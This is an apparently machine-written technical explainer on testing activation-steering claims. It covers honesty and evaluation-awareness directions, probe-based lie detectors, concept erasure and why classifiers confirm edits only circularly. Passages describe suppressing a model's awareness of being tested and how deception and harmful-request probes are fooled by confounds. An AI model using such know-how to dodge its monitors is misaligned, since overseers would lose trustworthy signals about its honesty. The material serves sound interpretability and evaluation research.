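# Testing claims about steering language models: held-out classifiers and calibration artifacts

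## What is a representation-level intervention, and what has to be shown for it to count as working?

A representation-level intervention changes the intermediate numbers that a language model computes while it is running. The prompt and the weights, the parameters that the model learned in training, stay the same. Researchers use these edits to make a model refuse more or fewer requests, answer more honestly, or behave during a test as if it were not being tested. The edits need no retraining, and a few dozen example texts can be enough to work out what to change. Researchers call this practice activation steering, activation engineering or representation engineering. The last name comes from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), whose main worked example was honesty.

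Zou and colleagues distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An honest model asserts what it believes, while a truthful model avoids asserting falsehoods, so a model that repeats a common misconception it believes is honest but untruthful. This makes honesty hard to measure, because checking an answer against the facts is much easier than checking it against the model's beliefs.

Making the edit takes only a few lines of code, but it is hard to determine what the edit did. Suppose a model's answers contain fewer falsehoods after someone adds an "honesty vector" to it. The model may have become more honest, or it may have become more cautious and now assert less of anything. The vector may also favour phrasings that happen to be common in true sentences.

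### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports edits to a 7-billion-parameter model in which this list has 3,584 entries.

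Each layer adds to the activation and does not overwrite it. If $h_\ell$ is the activation of some token after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $a_\ell$ is the output of the attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m_\ell$ is the output of a small network (the MLP) that transforms each token's activation on its own. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel through which the model's components exchange information. Addition is therefore a natural way to edit a transformer. A researcher who adds a vector at layer 12 does what the model's own components do at every layer, and all the later layers compute from the altered total.

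### Finding a direction

Steering rests on the assumption that a property such as honesty corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in activation space, so that moving further along it means more of the property. To find the direction for honesty, Zou and colleagues gave a model true statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest, and compared the activations.

The simplest comparison is the difference in means. Average the activations from the honest runs, average those from the dishonest runs, and subtract:

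$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{honest}} - \bar{h}_{\text{dishonest}}.$$

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the honest runs average $(4, 5)$ while the dishonest runs average $(1, 1)$. Then $v = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and dividing $v$ by 5 gives the unit vector $u = (0.6, 0.8)$.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that, of all fixed vectors one could add to the dishonest activations, the mean difference $v$ brings them closest to their honest counterparts in average squared distance. But the theorem does not address what distinguishes the two sets. As *LocUS* (2026) points out, a mean difference reflects every way the two sets of examples differ. If the honest examples also happen to be longer and more polite, $v$ partly represents length and politeness.

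The other common source of a direction is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes an activation and returns a probability that the text is honest:

$$p(\text{honest}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses a version without the offset to predict whether a model will call a tool, with a cut-off of 0.5. The weights $w$ form a vector with one entry per activation entry, so they also define a direction.

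The probe's direction need not be the same as $v$. Suppose that within each group the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The second number is noisier, so a good classifier gives it less weight. The ideal probe for these data has $w = (3, 1)$ and $b = -10.5$, and its direction lies about 35 degrees away from $v$, so the same examples produce two defensible "honesty directions". A direction that can be used to read a property well may not also control it. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports internal representations that become readable before they become causal.

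### Steering and ablation

The projection of an activation $h$ is how far it lies along a direction, computed as $h \cdot u$ for a unit vector $u$. For example, with $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, an activation $h = (2, 1)$ from a dishonest run has projection $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. This is closer to the dishonest average's projection of 1.4 than to the honest average's 6.4, so the activation looks dishonest. The probe gives it a probability of honesty of about 0.03. A real text has many tokens, each with its own projection, and *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) scores a whole prompt by the mean of these projections.

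Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha u.$$

With $\alpha = 4$, the activation moves to $(4.4, 4.2)$. Its projection is now 6, close to the honest average, and the probe's probability rises to 0.999. But adding $\alpha$ times any unit vector, even a random one, raises the projection onto that vector by exactly $\alpha$, so the classifier that supplied a direction cannot confirm that steering along it worked.

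The value of $\alpha$ means little unless we also know how the vector is scaled and how large the activations are. Some researchers add multiples of the raw vector $v$, and for them $\alpha = 1$ covers the whole gap between the means. Activations also differ in size between models and layers. *Therefore I am. I Think* mostly uses strengths of 4, 8 and 12, but one setting had much larger activations and needed proportionally larger values.

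Ablation removes the component that lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u.$$

If $v$ does not have length 1, the formula becomes $h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$. In the example, $(2, 1)$ becomes $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose projection onto $v$ is zero. The honest and dishonest averages both become $(0.16, -0.12)$, so the two groups no longer differ on average.

Zero isn't a neutral value, though. The dishonest average was 1.4, so ablating the "honesty component" leaves every activation, honest ones included, further towards the dishonest end than a typical lie. One way to avoid this is to replace the component with an ordinary value instead of deleting it. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) did something similar with individual neurons, fixing each chosen neuron at its average over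 reasoning text in which the model did not mention being tested.

Ablation can also fail to remove the property. If the researcher removes the probe's direction, $w$, instead of the mean difference, every activation then has a projection of zero on $w$. But the two group averages still lie 2.85 apart along the perpendicular direction, and a newly trained probe would detect this difference. This happens in real models too. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), removing a probe's direction affected behaviour but did not erase the target information.

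### Measuring how well a direction separates two groups

Two statistics recur in this literature. The first is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. A value well below 0.5 is still informative, because it means the classifier ranks the examples backwards. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions stay near 0.5 at every layer of six models, while trained directions reach 0.7 or more at telling evaluation prompts from ordinary ones.

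The other statistic is separation, or $d'$ (read "d-prime"), the distance between the two class means in units of their common standard deviation:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{honest}} - \mu_{\text{dishonest}}}{s}.$$

When the two groups have different spreads, researchers pool them into one value of $s$. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured $d'$ along the steering direction and found that behaviours whose examples separate better along that direction can also be steered more reliably.

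For bell-shaped scores with equal spread, the two statistics are linked by $\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The toy example gives these values:

| Direction | $d'$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, $v$ | 2.93 | 0.98 |
| Probe, $w$ | 3.61 | 0.995 |
| What remains after ablating $w$ | 1.48 | 0.85 |

An AUROC of 0.85 is a lot of surviving honesty information for an edit that removed "the honesty direction".

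All such numbers depend on which examples, classifiers or distributions the researcher held out. Held-out examples are new examples from the same source as those used to find the direction, such as more true statements under the same two instructions. A held-out classifier is one that was not used to find the direction or tune the intervention. A held-out distribution is data that differs systematically from the original data, such as the scenarios in which Zou and colleagues gave a model an incentive to lie but did not instruct it to lie or to be honest.

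### Four claims

"The steering worked" can mean any of the following:

1. The activations moved along the direction.
2. The model's representation of the property changed.
3. The model's behaviour changed.
4. The behaviour changed because the representation did.

Papers often run these together, and the evidence for one is usually poor evidence for the next.

The easiest thing to establish is that the activations moved. At the edited layer, this follows from the formula, so measuring it mostly confirms that the code runs. At later layers it has to be tested, because those layers can amplify or cancel the displacement. *Curveball Steering* (2026) therefore applies a classifier to steered activations from the model's last layer to check whether they have moved towards the target region. This is a reasonable check, but it only measures the activations' position.

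To say that the representation of honesty changed, one needs a measure that tracks more than $u$, which in practice means a held-out classifier and some reason to think it responds to honesty and not to politeness or length. Feng and colleagues apply this condition to their own result. Their intervention lowered a probe's score for unspoken awareness of being tested, and they note that the drop amounts to reduced awareness only if the probe captures that awareness correctly and the model represents it linearly. A direction that steers a model may also be one of several representations of the same concept, as Barez and colleagues warn in the case of refusal, and an edit to one may leave the others unchanged. Very strong steering can also produce activations that are hard to interpret. With $\alpha = 40$, the activation $(2, 1)$ moves to $(26, 33)$, which scores as extremely honest when projected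 onto $u$ but is far from anything the model produces by itself, so it isn't clear that "more honest" describes it.

Claims about behaviour have to be tested on the model's outputs. This doesn't require a probe, but it does require comparing the outputs with those of the unedited model and those produced by equally large pushes in random or unrelated directions, because a large enough push of any kind can change what a model writes. It is better to test several steering strengths than one. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), for instance, the honesty rate depends on the steering coefficient and reaches 60% at a coefficient of 1. The score also has to measure the behaviour claimed. A test of factual accuracy, for example, can't distinguish a model that has stopped lying from one that has started to get its facts right.

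A well-controlled change in behaviour supports only a fairly narrow claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If replacing an activation changes how often a model refuses, then intervening at that place changes refusal under the conditions the researchers tested. This doesn't show that they have found the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

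Most people care most about the claim that behaviour changed because the representation did, and evidence for the other three claims does not establish it. Suppose the honesty vector encodes both honesty and a tendency towards short answers. After steering, a held-out classifier reports more honesty and the outputs contain fewer falsehoods, but the falsehoods may have decreased because the answers are shorter. Feng and colleagues raise this problem for evaluation awareness. A vector that suppresses awareness of being tested may overlap with the representations that drive refusal. If it does, a change in both awareness and refusal does not show whether one caused the other.

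To separate the two routes, a researcher has to block one of them. One way is to repeat the edit while holding the suspected overlap at its original value, as Feng and colleagues did with refusal, and see how much of the effect remains. Zou and colleagues propose removing the identified activity to test whether the behaviour depends on it, then putting it back to test whether that is enough to restore the behaviour. If removing the activity doesn't change the behaviour, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same output another way.

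Shih and colleagues ask for something stricter. They distinguish changing the output, changing it through one particular direction, and changing a state that the model then uses in its computation, which they say are "often conflated in steering work". For honesty, the last would mean that the edit's effect depends on the facts the model has to report. If the prompt gives the day of a meeting as Tuesday, the edited model should report Tuesday, and its answer should change if the prompt is changed to Thursday. A vector that only makes answers sound frank would fail this test.

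Few steering experiments go that far, and a paper can reasonably stop earlier if it says so. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steers and ablates refusal directions and describes this as testing whether they are relevant to refusal, without claiming that they mediate it.

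## Why can the classifier that supplied the direction not confirm the result?

Suppose a researcher trains an honesty probe, steers a model along the probe's direction, and reports that the probe now classifies 98% of the dishonest runs as honest, up from 2%. The researcher could have calculated the 98% from the unsteered scores and the steering strength, without running the steered model. The figure would be the same even if steering had not made the model more honest.

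### The score-change identity

A linear classifier gives each activation a score, $s(h) = w \cdot h + b$, and compares it with a threshold. Steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, so the score changes by

$$s(h + \alpha v) - s(h) = w \cdot (h + \alpha v) + b - (w \cdot h + b) = \alpha\,(w \cdot v).$$

Both $h$ and $b$ cancel, so the score changes by the same amount for a true statement, a lie or a page of random characters. The model's later layers don't appear in the formula either, so the score is the same whether the model then answers honestly, ignores the added vector or produces gibberish.

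If the direction came from the classifier, then $v = w/\|w\|$ and the score changes by $\alpha\|w\|$. The score therefore rises for every positive $\alpha$, and a large enough $\alpha$ will push any activation's score above any threshold. The same is true of a mean-difference direction if the classifier is the projection onto it.

For example, suppose $w$ and $v$ are both the unit direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, $b = 0$, and a positive score counts as honest. The activation $(-2, -1)$ scores $-2$. Steering with $\alpha = 4$ moves it to $(0.4, 2.2)$, which scores $+2$. The activation $(10, -10)$ is far from the first one but also scores $-2$, and the same steering raises its score to $+2$.

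The 98% comes from the same arithmetic. If the scores of the dishonest runs are normally distributed with mean $-2$ and standard deviation 1, about 2% of them are positive. Steering adds 4 to every score, so about 98% are then positive. AUROC is no more reliable here, because the same shift gives the classifier an AUROC of 0.998 for telling steered activations from unsteered ones.

The identity is exact when the classifier is applied to the raw activation at the layer where the researcher adds the vector. Converting the score to a probability changes the size of the effect but not its sign. If the classifier first rescales every activation to a standard length, the change depends on $h$, but the score along $u$ still rises with every increase in $\alpha$. If the researcher steers at several layers, earlier additions alter the activation that reaches each later layer, so the identity describes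 each addition separately and not their total.

Ablation determines the score even more completely, because removing the component along $w$ leaves $w \cdot h' = 0$ and gives every activation the score $b$. The classifier can no longer rank anything, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, and a histogram of the scores is a single spike at $b$. The toy probe from the previous section, with $b = -10.5$, gives every text a probability of honesty of about 0.00003 after ablation.

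The original probe can fail after ablation even when the activation has lost no information. *Refit the Probe* gives a two-number example. Suppose the model writes the same fact $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Ablation gives $(0, y)$, so the old probe fails completely, but a new probe can still read $y$ perfectly from the second copy. Something similar happened in small trained networks. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, probe accuracy at one layer was 1.000 both before ablation and after ablation and refitting. In another type of network, which tracked whether a running count was odd or even, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 runs that removed one probe direction, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the accuracy before ablation.

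### A different classifier at the same layer

An obvious remedy is to test the edit with a classifier that played no part in finding the direction. This helps less than one might expect if the new classifier reads the same layer. For a classifier with weights $w$ and a steering vector $v$, both of length 1, the identity becomes

$$\Delta s = \alpha \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. So the classifier reports the angle, multiplied by a number the researcher chose. Anyone with the two vectors can compute it before the model runs.

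The same thing happens with the toy probe. It had no role in finding $u$, but its cosine with $u$ is 0.82 and its weights have length 3.16, so steering with $\alpha = 4$ adds $4 \times 3.16 \times 0.82 = 10.4$ to its score for every possible activation. This increase alone explains the jump from 0.03 to 0.999 in the previous section.

Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between them is close to 0. The squared entries of a random unit vector add up to 1, so each of the $d$ squared entries is $1/d$ on average, and the cosine between two random directions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for language models, the standard deviation is $1/64$, or about 0.016, so a push of 4 along a random direction typically moves an unrelated classifier's score by about 0.06.

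Two classifiers trained for the same concept are much closer together than that. Noël (2026) measured this for evaluation awareness in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. Noël wrote six framings that present a prompt as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, which make 36 pairs. Noël then applied each pair to the same task texts and extracted a direction from it in ten open-weight models. Two directions from the same pair, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Two from different pairs had a cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees.

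For unit-length classifiers, those cosines translate into score changes as follows:

| Where the second classifier's direction comes from | Cosine with the steering vector | Score change at $\alpha = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| The steering vector itself | 1 | 4.00 |
| Same prompt wording, different tasks | 0.9995 | 4.00 |
| Different prompt wording, same concept | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| Random direction, 4,096 dimensions | about ±0.016 | about ±0.06 |

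A classifier trained on new tasks with the old wording is, for this purpose, the source classifier again. It would be a mistake to call its agreement a replication. (The match isn't always this tight. With another researcher's prompts, whose surface form varied from item to item, Noël found a cosine of 0.931 between halves.)

The classifier built from different wording is harder to judge. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.37 would be 24 standard deviations from zero, so the score change it produces is not due to chance. The two sets of prompts led to overlapping directions. But the overlap existed before any steering, and it may come from the concept or from a formatting feature that both sets share. The test therefore compares the two training sets, and the steered model contributes nothing to it.

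The share of activations that cross the threshold is even less informative, because a larger $\alpha$ makes up for a smaller cosine. If $\alpha$ is large enough, any classifier with a positive cosine will give a positive score. Starting from a score of $-2$, the classifier with cosine 0.37 needs an $\alpha$ of just over 5.3 to turn positive, while a random direction with cosine $+0.016$ needs about 128.

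The angle between the steering vector and the classifier's direction is still worth checking because it takes almost no compute, and a cosine near zero suggests that the vector has little to do with what the classifier measures. But to learn how the edit affects the model, the researcher has to measure after the model has processed it, either at a later layer or in the generated text.

### A success rate that the probe defines

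Some steering methods define success by the output of the same classifier that supplied the direction. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *RAPTOR*, which is mainly about training good probes with little compute. They fit a logistic probe at each layer, tune the penalty on large weights, and use the normalised weights as the steering vector. For each prompt and layer, they then look for the smallest push along this vector that brings the probe's probability to 0.9999.

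The identity gives that push directly. A probability of 0.9999 corresponds to a score of $\ln(0.9999/0.0001) = 9.21$, so

$$\alpha = \frac{9.21 - s(h)}{\|w\|},$$

and no push is needed if the score is already higher. The activation that scored $-2$ in the example above, with weights of length 1, needs $\alpha = 11.21$. To steer away from a concept, the same method aims for 0.0001.

Gao and colleagues count a success whenever the final probability reaches the target. They tested probes for factual truth, hate speech, sarcasm and film-review sentiment, steering in both directions, with 1,152 to 1,664 combinations of layer and prompt per setting. The success rate was 1.000 in all eight settings. The method solves an equation for $\alpha$ and the metric then checks that $\alpha$ solves it, so a lower rate would have indicated a bug or a rounding error.

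The metric is still useful. A fixed $\alpha$ pushes too hard on some prompts and too little on others, whereas a target probability adapts the push to each prompt and leaves alone those that don't need it. Between 17% and 46% of the combinations needed no push. The strengths are also more informative than the success rate. The median push ranged from about 3.6 to 12.4 across settings, but the largest was 249, at one of the last layers steered. A developer would want to know that some layers need such extreme edits. The rule also makes two methods of finding directions easier to compare before someone judges the results by other means.

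Gao and colleagues use the probe in that last way themselves, and note that success on it does not guarantee good output. They gave the model 100 neutral film-review prompts with three random seeds each, and had another language model score the results from 1 to 10 without being shown which method had produced them. Of the 300 cases, 160 yielded valid text under every condition. In these cases, the strength of the intended sentiment averaged 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with a rival method's direction and 2.88 with theirs. The judge's score for overall steering success rose from 5.61 without steering to 6.05.

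Steering had a modest effect on the text, and the researchers' direction did better than the rival. But nobody could have guessed the size of the effect from a success rate of 1.000. In one printed example, the researchers steered a model towards hate speech, and it wrote, "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society." A single example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that steering towards a probe's "hate" end need not produce anything hateful.

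### The same problem in concept removal

Researchers in natural-language processing ran into this problem several years earlier, while trying to delete information from a model's representations. Much of that work concerned fairness. If a representation contained no trace of an author's race or gender, a system built on it could not discriminate on that basis.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, studied a method that deletes demographic information during training. A network learns to turn a tweet into a vector and to predict something harmless from it, such as whether the tweet is positive or negative. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the author's race from the same vector, and the first network is also trained to make the adversary fail. The race labels were estimated from dialect and location.

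The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the method worked by that measure. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a fresh classifier on its vectors. With the same architecture and data as the adversary, this classifier reached 56.0%. It reached 59.7% on tweets not used in the training. Fresh classifiers scored between 56.0% and 63.1% across four combinations of task and attribute, which also included gender and age, while the adversaries scored around 50%.

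A fresh classifier recovered race from the sentiment network 64.5% of the time when the network was trained without an adversary, and 56.0% of the time when it was trained with one. That is a real reduction, but the adversary's score had implied complete removal. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the recovery rate to 54.8%, but no configuration removed the information in every case. They also checked whether the network had merely memorised how to hide race in its training examples, but fresh classifiers could recover it there too. They advised that the adversary's score "cannot be trusted" without a check by a separately trained classifier, preferably on unseen data.

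A classifier is generally least reliable as evidence about an intervention that was trained against it, because training favours any change that moves the classifier's score, whether or not the property it is meant to measure changes.

Removal can mislead in the same way even without adversarial training. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed vector. Earlier researchers had defined a word's gender bias as its projection onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Hard debiasing, a popular method, set the projection onto a gender direction to zero for every word that isn't inherently gendered. This is ablation, and it eliminated those words' bias as measured by projection.

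Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest original gender bias, trained a new classifier on 1,000 of their vectors after hard debiasing, and used it to predict whether each of the other 4,000 had originally leaned male or female. Its accuracy was 88.88%, compared with 98.25% before debiasing. For a second method, designed to confine gender to one coordinate during training, accuracy was 96.53%, compared with 98.65% for ordinary embeddings. A simple clustering algorithm also split the 1,000 most biased words by gender without labels, with 92.5% accuracy for hard debiasing and 85.6% for the second method.

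A word was labeled "leaned male" if its original projection onto the gender direction was on the male side, so the new classifier was recovering the sign of the number that debiasing had erased. It could do this because the rest of the vector had hardly changed. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The gender direction was a good measure of the association, but part of the association was stored elsewhere in the vectors.

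### What erasure methods can guarantee

*LEACE* (2023) later made the goal of removal precise. It proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss function, if and only if the classes have the same average activation. These loss functions include the usual one for training a logistic probe.

One half of the proof shows that when the class averages are equal, a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess. For a linear classifier and a convex loss, replacing every activation with the average of its class can't increase the expected loss. If the averages are equal, this replaces every activation with the same point, so the classifier makes the same guess for all of them. Its expected loss on the original activations is therefore at least as high as that of the best constant guess.

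This explains why, in the toy example, ablating the mean difference $v$ defeats every linear probe while ablating the probe's own direction $w$ does not. The direction that classifies best may therefore be the wrong one to remove for erasure. LEACE also equalises the averages, but with the smallest possible average change to the activations.

In a 2023 experiment, researchers found the same pattern in a real model, Llama-2-7b-chat. They looked for a direction for utility, meaning how pleasant a described situation is, using pairs of sentences in which one situation was better than the other. They used half of about 13,700 training examples to find the directions. After removing a direction, they trained a new classifier on the other half and tested it on about 4,800 further examples.

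Logistic regression gave the best direction for classification, with an accuracy of about 83%, but removing that direction made no visible difference to what a new classifier could recover. Removing the difference-in-means direction worked far better, about as well as LEACE.

The new classifier performed at chance when the researchers trained it on the same half of the data that had supplied the mean difference, as the theorem requires, but it did better than chance when they trained it on the other half. The averages were now equal in the first half but only approximately equal in the whole population, so some linear information had survived. If the researchers had reused only the first half, they would have reported that the removal was perfect.

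He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, though in vision models rather than language models. They used LEACE to erase facial attributes from the vectors that four models computed for photographs, and averaged the results over 85 pairs of attributes. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used for the erasure had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 every time. On new photographs, linear probes reached 0.538 to 0.554. Small neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, reached 0.863 to 0.903.

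He and colleagues also found that equal averages over a whole population can hide differences within groups. In chest X-rays, the presence of a chest tube is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. After LEACE erased the tube from the X-ray vectors, the probe again scored 0.5 on the fitting data. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still distinguish those with a tube from those without (AUROC 0.771).

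## What must a classifier be held out from?

A held-out classifier can share an error with the source classifier, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that steering worked. Suppose the honest examples used to find a steering direction were shorter than the dishonest ones. A classifier trained on fresh examples from the same collection will also use length to predict honesty. If steering then makes the model's answers shorter but no more honest, both classifiers will score them as more honest.

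### Degrees of independence

A new classifier can differ from the source classifier in five ways, and each removes a different shared error.

| What is new | Shared error it removes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Accidents of the particular examples | Anything true of the whole collection |
| Prompt templates | Fixed wording, format and token positions | Features of the task that every template shares |
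| Dataset | Habits of one collection, such as its topics and style | Confounds that hold in both datasets |
| Source of labels | Systematic mistakes of one judge or labelling rule | Confounds in the texts, and mistakes that both judges make |
| Method of fitting | Quirks of one algorithm | Everything wrong with the data and labels |

At a minimum, the effect of steering should be measured on examples that weren't used to find the direction. For example, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) takes a direction for correctness from the first 200 questions of the TruthfulQA benchmark and measures the effect of steering on the other 617. This guards against a direction that fits quirks of the 200 questions, but not against one that fits an incidental pattern found throughout the benchmark.

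Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, re-ran several published probing tests with fixed word embeddings in place of a language model's activations. The embeddings separated held-out sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. They did about as well (0.84 to 0.88) at identifying the emotion in stories whose writer was told never to name it. So word associations alone can be enough for a probe to succeed on new items, even ones without the obvious keywords.

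The choice of prompt template can greatly affect a classifier's performance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites a finding from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that the choice of prompts for fitting accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC among some 2,000 deception probes scored on the same data. Some classifiers are less sensitive. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests a probe that reads the model's yes-or-no reply when asked whether it has just lied, and three wordings of that question gave median balanced accuracies of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79. Success on new templates is still limited evidence, because the new templates may pose the same task. One of Jayabahu's probes scored 0.93 to 0.98 on two templates not used in fitting, but they called for the same comparison of two quantities as the templates that were.

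Researchers often overlook the need to hold a classifier out from the process that produced the labels. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses half of its 100 items to find a direction and the other half to test it, but the same judging pipeline scores both the original evaluation and the steered outputs. If the pipeline wrongly scores some style of writing as the behaviour, splitting the items won't reveal the error.

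### Agreeing for the wrong reason

Suppose a model's activations contain one number for honesty and one for brevity. In the source data, honest answers average $(1, 2)$ and dishonest answers average $(-1, -2)$. Each number varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 1. Honest answers are therefore shorter, and the model represents length more strongly than honesty. The difference between the averages is $(2, 4)$, or $(0.45, 0.89)$ as a unit vector.

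A second researcher collects new examples from the same source and fits a logistic probe. Because the two numbers are equally noisy, the ideal probe has the same direction as the source classifier. The researcher has therefore rebuilt that classifier, even with new examples and a new fitting method.

Suppose also that an edit shortens the model's answers without making them more honest. When the unedited model processes these answers, its activations average $(-1, 2)$ instead of $(-1, -2)$. Each classifier's average score rises from $-2.24$ to $1.34$. With a threshold at zero, both now classify the typical lie as honest.

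A new dataset helps only if it breaks the link between honesty and length. One way is to collect equal numbers of short honest, long honest, short dishonest and long dishonest answers. Length then carries no information about honesty, so the ideal probe ignores it and has the direction $(1, 0)$. The two probes have these AUROCs:

| Test data | Probe from the source data | Probe from the balanced data |
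|---|---|---|
| Honest answers shorter | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| All answers the same length | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Honest answers longer | 0.03 | 0.92 |

After the edit, the balanced probe's average score is still $-1$, correctly indicating no change in honesty. But this probe is less accurate on the source data, so a researcher who chose between the two by that accuracy would discard it.

Length is a realistic confound. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that incorrect answers tend to be longer, and that simple length statistics often detect them as well as more elaborate methods do. *Rift* (2026) checks for this problem in a small model with 20 geographical facts. Its measure, based on the rank of a prompt's activations, was 49% higher for lies than for honest prompts, but the lie prompts were also longer. Padding the prompts to equal length reduced the gap to 33%, so length explained about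 a third of it, but the measure still ranked every lie above its honest counterpart.

In the worst case, the property and the confound agree on every training example. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing and illustrates it with a game where a model knows a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally but reverse it for a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted on those trials could be reading either, and testing it on more ally trials can't show which. Jayabahu fitted two such probes under different system prompts, and both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials. On the same set of rival trials, where the two labels differ, their AUROCs for the true bit were 0.080 and 0.986.

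Published lie detectors have similar problems. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, using data that reverse a suspected link between truth and some other feature. In one test, the model gets a sum such as 7 + 6 and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The false answer, [11], follows the instruction, while the true answer, (13), does not. Nearly all the existing probes scored below 0.5 on Llama 3.3 70B, so they tended to rank the false answer as more truthful.

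Two of those probes start from Zou and colleagues' contrast between honest and dishonest instructions, with almost the same wording and the same dataset. The original uses the main axis of variation among the paired differences and scored 0.069. The other uses logistic regression and scored 0.170. If a researcher had steered with one and checked the result with the other, a change in obedience could have looked like a change in honesty on both.

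von Klinski and colleagues also trained a probe of their own, adding questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on the bracket test, which is unsurprising because they had designed the training data to remove that confound. Its 0.976 on a separate role-play test is better evidence. There, true and false answers both followed a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." Passing tests for known confounds doesn't exclude unknown ones, however. On another model, Gemma 4, the probe from *Did you lie?* was nearly perfect on all three of their confound tests but scored 0.171 on the role-play test.

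One can also keep the confound and remove the property. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *False Sense of Security* for probes that detect harmful requests. They had a language model rewrite harmful prompts with the same grammar and length but harmless content, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes, which had been almost perfect on the original prompts, still flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. When Wang and colleagues also paraphrased the harmless versions to change their structure, the probes classified at least 83% of them as harmless. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases also exceeded 95% accuracy on most of the original datasets, which suggests that the probes could have scored well there without detecting harmfulness.

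Test data can be far from the training set and still preserve the confound. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) studied this early on with reward models, classifiers that choose the better of two responses to an instruction. A 30-billion-parameter model tuned on Python programming tasks was 84% accurate on questions about US history. The reward models tended to prefer text that is predictable to a language model, and good responses are often more predictable in both subjects, so this accuracy may not show that the model had learned what makes a response good. When a prompt offered 100 dollars for answering incorrectly, models tuned on standard data often failed. Clymer and colleagues built 69 such shifts and kept the 15 hardest as a benchmark. Even the methods that generalised best were near or below chance on 6 of them.

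### Where to read the classifier

At the edited layer, the change in a classifier's score follows from the angle between the steering vector and the classifier's weight vector, so the effect of steering has to be measured outside that layer.

One option is a later layer. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector added at layer 12 is still part of the total at layer 20. If $h_L$ is the unsteered activation at a later layer, the steered one is

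$$h'_L = h_L + \alpha v + r,$$

where $r$ is the change in what the layers in between wrote. A classifier's score changes by $\alpha(w \cdot v) + w \cdot r$. The first term is the carried-over vector, and only the second depends on what the model did with it. The researcher should therefore subtract $\alpha v$ before applying the classifier. If $w$ and $v$ have length 1 and a cosine of 0.37, steering with $\alpha = 4$ adds 1.5 through the carried-over vector alone, so a total rise of 1.9 contains a response of only 0.4.

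*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) edits activations at layer 16 and compares the resulting activations with reference data at layers 20 to 31. The match depends on steering strength in much the same way at every layer, which the paper interprets as a structured downstream response. But the vector carried over from layer 16 would produce some of that similarity even if the later layers did not respond to it.

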